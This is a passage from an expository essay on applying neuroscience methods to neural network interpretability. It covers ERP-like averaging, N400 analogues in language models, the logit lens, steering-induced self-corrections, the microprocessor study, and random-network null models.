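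Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and strong ones garbled the answers or took over the conversation. The 20% was measured at the best layer and strength, and other settings did worse. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If injections were rare, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber real detections, as with the deception probe.

Injection is also unnatural, and Lindsey doesn't claim that the model's other statements about itself are accurate. The experiment shows that information about a disturbance sometimes reaches the model's report, but it can't show that the same route is active when nobody has disturbed the model. Single-cone stimulation posed the same problem for colour vision.

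### Questions that intervention leaves open

Repeating an ablation on the same prompt adds no information, so a researcher has to vary the prompt to find out how general an effect is. If an ablation has the predicted effect on all 100 prompts drawn at random from a set, up to about 3% of that set could still be exceptions, and the experiment gives no evidence about other kinds of prompts.

Changing one part also doesn't establish the role of the others. Jazayeri and Afraz consider an experimenter who uses light to control the neurons that run from area A to area B, and finds that both B's activity and the animal's behaviour change. This shows that the neurons affect both, but the link between B's activity and the behaviour is still only a correlation, because the neurons may have affected the behaviour by another route. In an artificial network, a researcher can test this by changing A while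 holding B at its original value. If the behaviour still changes, at least part of the effect bypasses B.

Even a large set of interventions can be consistent with several explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes this to overdetermination, in which several mechanisms are each enough to produce the same behaviour. The paper recommends more targeted interventions, and notes that some causal methods have produced explanations even for networks with random weights. In the example with A and B, the results of ablating each unit separately fit two incompatible explanations: that neither unit matters, or that each backs up the other. Ablating both units together rules out the first explanation.

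Finally, the researcher still has to work out what the intervention changed. Suppose adding a direction makes a model admit its mistakes more often. The direction might represent honesty, a formal tone, low confidence or a tendency to apologise, since each would predict the same result. To choose between these interpretations, the researcher has to test cases where they predict different behaviour, such as a question on which the honest answer is a confident one. If adding the direction also makes the model hedge on that question, "honesty" is the wrong label for it.

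## ERP-like averaging of responses around an event

Researchers who patch or steer a network often try many layers and tokens before finding a combination that works. Averaging the network's responses around an event, such as an unexpected word or the correction of a mistake, could narrow the search by showing when activity changes. A network runs in ordered steps rather than milliseconds, so researchers have to decide which steps to treat as time.

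### Averaging over different inputs

In the earlier EEG example, averaging 100 trials reduced 20 microvolts of noise to 2, so that a 5-microvolt response stood out. This works only if the response comes at the same delay after the event each time. Suppose the response is a 50-millisecond pulse whose start varies evenly over 200 milliseconds. At any moment, at most a quarter of the trials contain the pulse, so the average never rises above 5 × 50/200 = 1.25 microvolts, below the remaining 2 microvolts of noise.

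A network's response to a repeated input normally has no such noise to average out. Krug and Stober (2020), in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, therefore average over different inputs that contain the same event. If the event occurs at step tᵢ of input i, and aᵢ(t) is a unit's activation at step t, the event-locked average k steps from the event is

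R(k) = mean over i of aᵢ(tᵢ + k) − b(k),

where b(k) is the corresponding average over a comparison set.

Averaging removes the effects of whatever else differs between the inputs, such as the speaker's voice. But those effects are part of the network's processing, and averaging can hide them. If a unit's activation rises by 1 when a woman makes a certain sound and falls by 1 when a man does, its average over equal numbers of men and women is zero, even though it responds every time. Averaging keeps the effects of anything that regularly accompanies the event. If "t" often follows "s" in the recordings, some of the average response around "t" will be a response to "s".

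### Sounds and letters in a speech recogniser

Krug and Stober studied an 11-layer convolutional network that takes a spectrogram (the intensity of a sound in 128 frequency bands over time) and outputs a sequence of letters. In 2018 they had introduced neuron activation profiles, which record how each unit typically responds to a particular letter or phoneme (a distinct sound of the language). To combine recordings with different timing, they sorted the activations along the time axis, which discarded their original order.

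The 2020 version keeps the order by aligning the recordings first. For each layer, the program finds the moment when strong activation coincides with a large gradient, meaning that a small change in activation would have a large effect on the predicted letter. It crops the recording so that this moment is in the middle. It then averages the activations over all examples of a phoneme and subtracts the average over the whole data set, because some units are active whatever the sound. Finally, it averages the sizes of the gradients, scales them to between 0 and 1, and uses them as a mask:

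profile = mask × (average for the phoneme − average for all data).

If a unit averages 0.9 for a phoneme and 0.6 overall, and the mask is 0.5, its profile has a value of (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.15 at that moment. A unit that averages 2 for everything has a value of zero because its average for the phoneme is the same as its overall average.

Krug and Stober got sensible results when they applied the method to the input itself. The vowels in "father" and "cat" both had a strong band near 700 Hz, but the second band was near 1,200 Hz for "father" and 1,900 Hz for "cat". The profile for "t" showed a drop from high to low intensity at all frequencies. Krug and Stober also generated an artificial input that strongly activated the five second-layer units most responsive to the "cat" vowel. This input had high intensity around 700 and 1,900 Hz, which supports the vowel's profile.

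In every layer, the profiles shrank to zero away from the middle. Krug and Stober infer that the network doesn't use the full stretch of sound and could be made smaller. But part of this pattern may come from the method. Fifty random values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 have a maximum of about 2.2 on average. Aligning many such sequences at their maximum and averaging them gives a peak of 2.2 with values near zero on either side. Subtracting an overall average aligned in the same way would remove most of this peak from the activations. Krug and Stober don't subtract a baseline from the gradients, though, so the mask can still favour the middle. Neighbouring sounds also vary from one recording to the next, so responses to them tend to cancel. Training a smaller network and measuring its errors would be a more direct test.

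Krug and Stober then clustered the profiles and measured how distinct the clusters were with the silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a profile's average distance from others in its own cluster and b is its average distance from the nearest other cluster. With a = 2 and b = 5, s is 0.6. In the deeper layers, phonemes formed more distinct clusters than letters, although the network had learned only to predict letters. The score for phonemes was highest in layer 9, but the clusters there were large and mixed different types of phoneme. Recognisable categories appeared from layer 10. Layers 10 and 11 have far more units than the others, which changes the distances, so the scores can't show exactly where the categories emerge. The phoneme labels also came from a program that converts spelling to pronunciation, so they don't always match what the speaker said.

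EEG researchers often display responses as a map of the scalp. A network's units have no position, so Krug and Stober trained a version of the recogniser with its units arranged in grids (*Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*, 2019). A term in the training loss encouraged neighbouring units to have similar weights. The maps still needed smoothing before they were easy to read. They found the region that responded most to each phoneme and generated inputs that activated it strongly, but these inputs didn't resemble the phoneme. The "t" sound activated many regions at once. Krug and Stober suggest encouraging neighbouring units to have similar activations instead of similar weights, which is closer to what TopoLM later did for language.

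Here, steps in the recording correspond to milliseconds of sound. A peak 40 milliseconds after the middle shows which part of the recording the unit was responding to. It doesn't show that the network took 40 milliseconds to respond, because the network can process the whole recording at once.

### Unexpected words

In a language model, a token's position in the text is the closest equivalent to a moment in a recording. Event-locked averaging can show which activations change at an unexpected word and whether the change persists at later tokens.

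Two ERPs have inspired most of this work. The N400 is a negative wave about 400 milliseconds after a word, and it is larger when the word's meaning doesn't fit the context. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) gives the classic example of a sentence about spreading warm bread with socks. The P600 is a positive wave about 600 milliseconds after a word. Researchers first linked it to grammatical errors and later to other cases where a reader has to reanalyse a sentence. *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) lists four endings for a sentence in which a storyteller turns any incident into an amusing "anecdote". Changing the last word to "hearse" produces an N400, "anecdotes" produces a P600, and "antidote" produces both. The interpretation of these waves is unsettled even in people, and *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) notes that exactly what triggers the N400 is still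 an open question.

Many studies use language models to predict the size of these waves in people. The usual measure is surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. *Decomposition of surprisal* uses this approach to explain both the N400 and the P600. Such studies use the model's output to explain brain responses, so they don't show how activity inside the model changes.

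An internal measure came from Rabovsky, Hansen and McClelland (2018), in *Modelling the N400 brain potential as change in a probabilistic representation of meaning*. They built a small network with a layer that represents the meaning of the sentence so far, and proposed that the N400 reflects how much each new word changes that layer:

update = Σᵢ |aᵢ(n) − aᵢ(n−1)|,

where aᵢ(n) is unit i's activation after word n. If three units go from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the update is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.

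*Meaning in brains and machines* (Lindborg and Rabovsky, 2021) extended the idea to GPT-2 and natural sentences. In one quantitative and four qualitative experiments, updates in the model's internal state matched several known N400 effects but not all. Such updates are harder to measure in a transformer because it has no single running summary like the layer in the smaller network. It starts a new residual stream vector at every token, so activations at neighbouring positions differ partly because the words differ. Comparing the same word in two contexts, such as "socks" after "He spread the warm bread with" and after "He put on his warm", would separate the effect of context from that of the word.

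Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *In Machina N400*, looked for the effect in each layer of Phi-2, a model with 32 layers and 2.7 billion weights. They used 1,520 sentences, half with a plausible final word ("The baker near the school bakes bread") and half with an implausible one ("sunlight"). They trained a probe on each layer and scored it by how often it ranked an implausible sentence above a plausible one, where chance is 0.5. The score was reliably above chance only in layers 18 to 30 and peaked at 0.72 in layer 22. They compare this with influential theories of human reading, which hold that people work out a sentence's structure before its full meaning.

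However, the probe received only one number per sentence, the average of all activations in the layer across all tokens. Opposite changes in different units can cancel out, so the low scores in the first 17 layers can't show that those layers lack information about the anomaly. Averaging over the sentence also dilutes the response. Phi-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations before the final word are identical in both versions of a sentence. With ten tokens, a change of 1 at the last token shifts the average by only 0.1.

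The plausible and implausible endings were also different words, so the probe may have detected something about "sunlight" itself rather than its poor fit with "bakes". ERP researchers can avoid this problem by using each word in both conditions. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou acknowledge that words shared between the training and test sentences could have inflated the scores, and that the model could have relied on the fixed position of the anomaly.

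They also estimated how many dimensions the activity varied in, using the participation ratio (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. Variances of 5 and 5 give a ratio of 2, while 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2. In the first six layers, the ratio was up to 1.9 higher for implausible sentences than for plausible ones. The ratios were equal around layer 12, and in later layers the ratio for implausible sentences was slightly lower. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou liken this to an N400 followed by a P600. But a more varied set of implausible words could also raise the ratio in early layers. The experiment also had no ungrammatical sentences, so it couldn't test for a P600-like response.

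There is little published evidence for N400-like activity inside language models, and even less for a P600-like response. It is also unclear where a P600-like response should appear. A delayed reaction to a word could occur in deeper layers at the same token or in the activations at later tokens, and neither layers nor tokens convert naturally to 600 milliseconds. Experiments that put the strange word at the end of the sentence leave almost no later tokens to examine.

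### Depth and the logit lens

The order of the layers is another candidate for time. The logit lens is a simple way to follow a prediction through them. It takes the residual stream vector xₗ after layer l and decodes it as though it had come from the last layer:

pₗ = softmax(U · norm(xₗ)).

Here U is the matrix that normally turns the final vector into a score for each token, norm is the final rescaling, and softmax makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Ireland is", and only "London" and "Dublin" are possible. If London scores 3 and Dublin scores 2 after layer 12, Dublin has a probability of 27%. If Dublin's score rises to 6 by the last layer while London's stays at 3, Dublin's probability is 95%. Averaging over many such questions can show the layer at which the right answer usually overtakes the alternatives.

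Decoding in this way is possible because every layer adds to the same vector. But ordinary training optimizes only the prediction decoded from the last layer. A middle layer may hold the answer in a form that U can't decode, so a poor prediction from the lens doesn't prove that the information is missing. Researchers can train a separate translation for each layer, but the translation, like a probe, may extract information that the network doesn't use.

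If processing runs in rough stages, the lens should work worst in the early layers. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) summarises earlier findings that lower layers mainly represent individual words and local grammar, while upper layers represent structure that depends on the wider context. In models that read left to right, information about the current token fades with depth and information about the next one builds up. So a strange prediction from layer 3 may only mean that the layer's vector still mostly represents the current word.

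*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) compared next-word probabilities from inner layers with human data. Earlier layers matched how long readers looked at each word, a fast measure, while later layers matched slower measures such as the N400. This is the best support for treating layer depth as something like time, but it concerns only the order of events. If the N400 matched layer 24 best, dividing 400 milliseconds by 24 would not give a layer's duration, because a faster chip would run the same layers in less time.

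A component's depth can also be much greater than the number of calculation steps leading to it. For example, a component in layer 22 might read only what layer 2 wrote to the residual stream, which would make it an early step in the calculation despite the 19 layers in between.

Some networks avoid part of this problem by applying the same layers repeatedly. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that passes its activations through one block of four layers as many times as the user chooses. Its developers varied the number of passes during training, so its output layers learned to decode the result of every pass. Unlike the logit lens, decoding after pass 10 gives exactly what the model would output if it stopped there.

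Cui and Ye followed the probabilities of four possible answers over 30 passes on 260 questions. They counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three passes and a different one later led for at least three and won. This happened in 32% of cases. For example, when asked what starfish are, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance level of 25%, but their percentages for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so a third is the fairer comparison, and 72% is still well above that.

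About half of the reversals (52%) ended on the correct answer. Cases with a reversal had 34% higher accuracy than those without, and Cui and Ye conclude that revising makes the model more accurate. But the two groups contain different cases, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

As in EEG, averaging misaligned responses can hide abrupt changes. If one probability jumps from 0 to 1 at pass 8 and another at pass 16, their average is ½ from pass 8 to pass 15, which looks like gradual change or lasting doubt. Cui and Ye average each question over 25 orderings of the answers, so a smooth curve could conceal abrupt switches at different passes. Aligning every run on its own reversal before averaging would show how sudden the switches are.

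### Corrections and changes of plan

The event can be a step in a model's own written reasoning, such as abandoning an approach. Aligning activity to such events can show what changes inside the model before any sign of it is visible in the text.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, came close to producing an ERP for a language model. They steered Llama-3.3-70B towards features unrelated to the user's question. In one case, they asked the model to explain how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began writing about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. Such restarts occurred in 7.4% of steered answers and in none of the 7,892 answers without steering.

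McKenzie and colleagues aligned 146 successful corrections on the first token of the correcting phrase and averaged the activations of two sets of features in bins of about six tokens. The first set contained 26 features that had differed between answers paired with their own questions and answers paired with the wrong ones. Their activations averaged 0.0119 in the off-topic text and 0.0058 after the correction, compared with 0.0027 in ordinary answers, and began falling shortly before the correction. The second set contained features with labels such as "apologize" and "mistake". Their activations were low at first, started to rise as the correction approached and peaked just after it began.

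The early rise suggests that the model's activity changes before it writes "Wait". But the bins are coarse, and fitting a smooth curve through them can make a change that starts at the correction appear to start a little earlier. The peak after the correction is unsurprising, since features for apologising should respond when the model writes an apology.

Ablation provides some evidence that the first set of features contributes to restarts. Zeroing the 26 features lowered the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing similar random features did not lower it. Yet about half of the 26 were no more active in off-topic text than in on-topic text. On a separate set of questions, ablating the features that were more active off topic reduced corrections about as much as ablating those that were less active. The averaged curve therefore combines features that behave differently and can't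 be read as the time course of a single error detector.

Another control tested whether steering triggers the correction. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. The off-topic words alone are therefore enough to prompt a correction. This complication applies to generated text in general, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input. Given the same preceding tokens and no steering, a transformer computes the same activations whether it wrote those tokens or someone else did.

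In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) examined corrections that occur without steering. They took 620 reasoning texts generated by a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, cut each one just before the first "wait", and used a version of attribution patching to estimate how much each of 32,768 features raised or lowered the probability of that word. They then steered the model with the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

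Many of the features that raised it produced little except repetitions of "wait". Some that lowered it led the model to start over, express uncertainty or finish its answer. These results suggest that activity at the preceding token influences what kind of reasoning follows, although the examples came from steering on a single problem. The study also covers only one token before each event, so it can't show how the activity builds up.

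The same word can mark different events. *Oops, Wait* (2026) located each "wait" relative to the point where the probability of the answer jumps. Some came before the jump, when the model was reconsidering, and others came after it, when the model was checking or restating its answer. Averaging over every "wait" would mix the two. The choice of token also matters. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that the ability to decode error signals depends critically on token position, and cites earlier work in which information about truthfulness was concentrated at the answer tokens. An average aligned to the end of the sentence could miss that information.

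Token counts aren't a stable measure of duration either. "Wait" takes one token, while "Hold on, that can't be right" takes several, and a gap of 40 tokens between a mistake and its correction may contain one step of reasoning or five. Evidence on spontaneous changes of plan is still limited. McKenzie and colleagues follow activity through the whole event, but only for events caused by steering, while Troitskii and colleagues study spontaneous events at a single token.

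### Oscillations and field potentials

EEG researchers also study rhythms, such as alpha waves at 8 to 13 cycles per second. Like ERPs, these rhythms arise when the small electrical effects of many synchronized neurons add up to a field. An ordinary feedforward network has no electrical field. A researcher could sum the activations in a layer, but the result would depend on which units they included and on signs that are often arbitrary. The network also has no feedback loop through which activity could circulate, and each unit produces one value per input instead of a signal that continues over time.

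Researchers can still look for patterns that repeat across tokens. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) applies frequency tagging, a technique from brain research, to language models. The experimenter presents material at a regular rate and looks for activity at the same rate. If every sentence has four one-token words, a unit that responds at the end of each sentence will respond every four tokens. However, the experimenter put that rhythm into the text, and its frequency is measured in cycles per token instead of cycles per second.

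Recurrent networks can generate rhythms without any input, because their activity feeds back into itself. Two units are enough to do this. If each step changes their values from (a, b) to (−b, a), then (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and then (1, 0) again, and the cycle repeats. The cycle takes four steps, but a step has a duration only if the designer assigns one.

Spiking networks do have such a duration. Their units add up input over time and send a brief pulse when the total reaches a threshold. Bittar and Garner (2024), in *Exploring neural oscillations during speech perception via surrogate gradient spiking neural networks*, trained one to recognise phonemes, using steps of 2 milliseconds. Without input or pulses, and leaving aside a slower adaptation current, a unit's internal value shrinks at each step by a factor of

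α = exp(−2/τ),

where τ is a time constant between 3 and 25 milliseconds that the network learns. With τ = 10, the unit keeps 82% of its value from one step to the next.

Bittar and Garner added up the pulses in each layer to get a signal like an EEG recording. They then tested whether the strength of fast rhythms depended on the phase of slower ones, which neuroscientists have observed in people listening to speech. As a control, they cut the fast signal at a random point and swapped the two pieces, which disrupts its timing relative to the slow one. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate how much coupling to expect by chance. They counted a result only if two measures of coupling were both significant at the 5% level.

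They ran 5,120 tests on each trained network, covering 64 recordings, 10 combinations of layers and 8 pairs of frequency bands. In the standard network, 442 tests, or 8.6%, were significant. If the two measures always agreed, chance could produce up to 256. The untrained network is therefore an important comparison, and it showed no significant coupling, even in its active layers. In trained networks, most kinds of background noise also produced no significant coupling, although a babble of voices sometimes produced it. This is good evidence that the coupling depends on both training and speech-like input.

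The function of the coupling is less clear. Bittar and Garner report that more coupling in the last layer was associated with fewer recognition errors, but total coupling didn't follow that pattern across their networks. The standard network had a phoneme error rate of 20.5%. A version with no recurrent connections or adaptation, in which each unit was either purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, had 1,156 significant couplings and an error rate of 30.7%.

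The network may also be copying the rhythm of speech instead of producing its own. Speech has a rhythm of about four syllables per second, and the network's slow waves partly followed it. Disrupting the timing of the pulses without changing their number would test whether recognition depends on the rhythm.

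## Testing the methods where the right answer is known

An untrained copy, like the one Bittar and Garner used, can show that a finding depends on training, but not that the researcher has explained it correctly. Testing the explanation requires a system that is already understood, such as an old computer chip. When two researchers tried the usual methods of neuroscience on one, they got results that looked much like findings about brains but explained very little about the chip.

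### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had worked out how the chip's 3,510 transistors connect by dissolving its casing in acid and photographing the silicon through a microscope. The team's simulator calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data for each second of activity.

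Jonas and Kording used three games as the chip's "behaviours" (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and lacked the controls, so the recordings cover the chip starting each game and drawing its first few hundred frames.

Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and then fetches the next. One instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers (stores that hold one byte each). An arithmetic unit does the adding. It consists of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful method would recover at least part of this hierarchy.

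Jonas and Kording first analysed the wiring, using an algorithm designed for maps of neurons to sort the transistors around three registers into types by their connections. The types made some sense. One contained transistors that hold a stored bit, two contained mostly inverters, which swap 1s and 0s, and another controlled how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and nobody could work out the cycle of fetching and decoding instructions from the list of types. The wiring diagram was still valuable because the simulator could not have been built without it.

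Jonas and Kording then simulated lesions by forcing each transistor on in turn and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors the lesion made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) None of the 186 specialises in a particular game, though a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that they do. They belong to parts such as adders, which any program can use. If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games that subtracts before its first frame, a transistor needed only for subtraction would seem specific to Donkey Kong until somebody tested a fourth game that subtracts. Researchers using the theory-of-mind localizer may have made a similar mistake with units that models need for tracking objects.

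The chip is an especially harsh test of lesions because the rules of each game are in the cartridge's code, so lesioning the processor could not locate them. By contrast, a trained network's weights hold both what it has learned and the machinery for using it.

To plot tuning curves, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike and compared a transistor's recent spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors had strong preferences for certain brightnesses, but none of the five shown has a direct role in setting brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the transistors' activity and the brightness both change with the stage of the game.

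They also looked at 64 transistors together. Any two were almost uncorrelated, but a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how many would switch on at once, because small correlations add up across many pairs. If 64 units have equal variance and every pair correlates at 0.05, the variance of their total is about 4.2 times (1 + 63 × 0.05) what it would be if they were independent. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in neurons and taken it as a clue to how the cells interact, but the chip also produces it even though its transistors interact in a very simple way.

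The closest analogue of a brain scan was the switching activity in each region of the chip, averaged and smoothed over time. These averages resembled real brain signals, with different rhythms in different regions and a spread of power across frequencies that some neuroscientists interpret as a sign of a critical state. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation and are a poor guide to where information goes.

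Jonas and Kording then used the averages to estimate which regions influence which, with a method called Granger causality. It predicts a signal Y from its own past, then adds the past of another signal X:

Y(t) = Σₖ aₖY(t−k) + Σₖ bₖX(t−k) + error.

If the second sum improves the prediction, the analyst counts X as an influence on Y. The method correctly identified that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, and that the decoder affects the status bits. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. A shared cause can produce a false positive like this. If a clock signal reaches X one step before it reaches Y, the past of X will help to predict Y even though neither affects the other.

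Finally, Jonas and Kording recorded all 3,510 transistors at once and summarised the activity as a mixture of six non-negative time courses. They compared each with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. This was the most successful of the analyses because it recovered real variables, but knowing that the chip has a clock and a memory doesn't explain how it adds. The analysis also relied on knowledge that isn't available for a brain. They chose six time courses because six gave the most interpretable results, and they picked the clearest matches from 150 comparisons with signals they already understood.

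They think they could have done better with experiments that isolate one operation, such as running the same sum repeatedly, or with a theory that gave them reason to look for adders. Ameisen and colleagues did something like the first when they ran 10,000 sums through Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Whether a chip is a fair test

A method could fail on the chip and still work on a brain, because the two differ in many ways, most of which Jonas and Kording list themselves. Neurons are analogue and slow, and they work in parallel on a scale no processor matches. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. The brain evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years.

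Jonas and Kording reply that several of the differences should have made the chip easier. It has one kind of transistor, few modules and no randomness, and they could record and alter all of it. Brains also contain rhythms and parts that switch their inputs and outputs, so Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful there. I accept their point about difficulty, but it doesn't settle whether the methods suit the chip. A method for finding information spread over many units with overlapping jobs has little to find in a chip whose designer gave each transistor its own place in a circuit.

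Lindsay favors trained networks because of that fit. She argues that many neuroscientists already picture the brain as a population of simple input-output devices, so their tools suit networks for the same reason they seem to suit brains.

### Grading a method by its predictions

Lindsay tests a method by whether it leads to a confirmed prediction, and she divides the outcomes into four grades. In the lowest, the analysis gives nothing, or nothing anyone can interpret. In the second, it gives some intuition, but too vague to suggest an experiment. In the third, the result is clear enough to guide an experiment, and in the highest, the experiment confirms the result.

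Her worked case is a network that classifies handwritten digits while ignoring several types of visual noise added to the images. The method is demixed principal component analysis, which looks for directions in activation space that each reflect one aspect of the task. It starts by splitting a unit's average activation for digit d and noise type n into

x(d, n) = m + a(d) + b(n) + c(d, n),

where m is the overall average, a is the effect of the digit, b is the effect of the noise and c is whatever depends on the combination. Suppose a unit averages 5 for a blurred 3, 7 for a speckled 3, 9 for a blurred 8 and 11 for a speckled 8. Then m is 8, the digit shifts the value by 2 either way, the noise shifts it by 1, and c is zero.

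If every direction the method finds still mixes digit and noise, the result is inconclusive. If some directions reflect only the noise, the researcher can test the hypothesis that the layer keeps the two kinds of information apart. Removing the noise directions from the activations should then make the network classify digits more accurately. This is a demanding prediction, because most disturbances make a network worse. If accuracy doesn't improve, the analysis may still have described the layer correctly, because removing the noise directions changes nothing when later layers already ignore them.

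Lindsay offers this case as an illustration and did not run the experiment. She wants researchers to try each tool on many networks, or many tools on one network, choosing the combinations in advance and publishing every result. Lindsay and David Bau, who also worked on the causal tracing of facts, argued for such tests again in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023), mainly as a way to learn about the tools, but also about networks and brains. According to a workshop report in The Transmitter, Lindsay has also suggested that the fields studying brains and AI systems could merge into one called "neural systems understanding".

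A researcher can also build a network around a known algorithm. Tracr, for example, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so a method's findings can be checked against the program. The mechanism is known, as it was for the chip, and the network has the architecture of a language model. But Lindsay's worry that hand-made tests favour tools that find simple mechanisms applies here too. A method's success on a compiled network is therefore weaker evidence about how it will perform on a trained one than its failure would be.

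Researchers who have the right model of a neural system may not be able to tell that it is right. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) examined this problem in *System Identification of Neural Systems* and found that scores of how similarly two systems respond are of limited use for identifying the larger features of a system's architecture.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found voxels that appeared to respond, because it tested a great many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. When the researchers applied a correction, no voxels appeared to respond.

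The arithmetic is the same for units. Suppose a researcher tests 600 units that have nothing to do with a task and counts any result with p below 0.05 as significant. On average, 600 × 0.05 = 30 units will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that none passes is 0.95⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100 trillion. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, the chance of any false positive is at most 5%.

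Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real effects easier to miss. The stricter threshold requires an effect of about 3.9 standard errors instead of 2. A real effect that averages 3 standard errors would pass the ordinary threshold about 85% of the time but the corrected one only about 17% of the time. In one experiment in *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), the usual corrected brain map had a single active cluster, on the right side. When Taylor and colleagues faded out the weaker results instead of hiding them, a similar but weaker response appeared on the left. They recommend publishing maps in this form. A localizer that keeps the top 1% of units also hides the rest, including units that only just missed the cutoff.

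### Networks that have learned nothing

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues based a test on the salmon study. They gave the language model BERT random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several principal components of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe told positive from negative better than chance.

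Correcting for the number of tests would not remove every such result, because a random network's activations do carry information about the text, whereas the salmon's voxels carried none about the photographs. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so the average over a sentence works like a scrambled word count, and it changes if "awful" is replaced with "superb". The mistake is to conclude that the network computed this information.

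Méloux and colleagues therefore compare the trained network with many random copies. If T is the score of an explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, and B is the number of copies, then

p = (1 + the number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If 6 of 100 copies match the trained network, p is 7/101, or about 0.07. If none does, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

They tried this on three probing tasks. With 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the copies. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, so much of the model's apparent knowledge of geography was present before any layer had processed them. After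 passing through layers with random weights, they still accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the gap was about 25 standard deviations. Chance can't explain that gap, but it is so many standard deviations wide only because the random copies all scored nearly the same.

The sentiment result shows that this kind of probe, on this many reviews, can't be used to determine whether BERT learned anything about sentiment. The probe used only averages over whole sentences, which work well for counting words but discard most of what the layers might add.

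Other methods have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Heap and others in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. The cause is probably similar, since text has its own structure and a random network preserves some of it. They also cite experiments in which saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer, still looked plausible after researchers randomised the classifier's weights. Interventions don't solve the problem either, since Sutter and colleagues proved that existing methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can, in general, find a match in a random network.

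### Choosing a null model

A random copy is one kind of null model, and Méloux and colleagues suggest several others. Researchers can randomise only one block of layers to test what it contributes, use a partly trained copy to find out what later training added, or shuffle the labels to see how well the method fits labels unrelated to the text. Shuffling would reveal a chance result like the salmon's, but not the problem with the random BERT, because the probe does better with the true labels than with shuffled ones.

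Another option is to rotate the activations at random. This mixes the units but keeps all the information, so a simple probe can do equally well before and after. Rotation is therefore a good null model for claims about individual units but a poor one for claims about what a layer encodes. If a localizer finds equally selective "units" after a random rotation, selectivity does not distinguish the original units from random mixtures of them.

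These checks take little compute. Most need no training, and 20 random copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05 in a single test. A researcher who tested 600 units separately would need 11,999 copies to pass the corrected threshold of 0.05/600, or 1/12,000, because the smallest p-value that B copies can give is 1/(B + 1). It is better to compare the highest score among the 600 units in the trained network with the highest score in each copy. This is one test, so 20 copies are enough.

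### Several explanations for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network a very weak test. An explanation can pass and still be one of many that fit equally well. They call a question identifiable if the possible evidence singles out one answer, and argue that the most common questions in interpretability are not identifiable, for one of two reasons.

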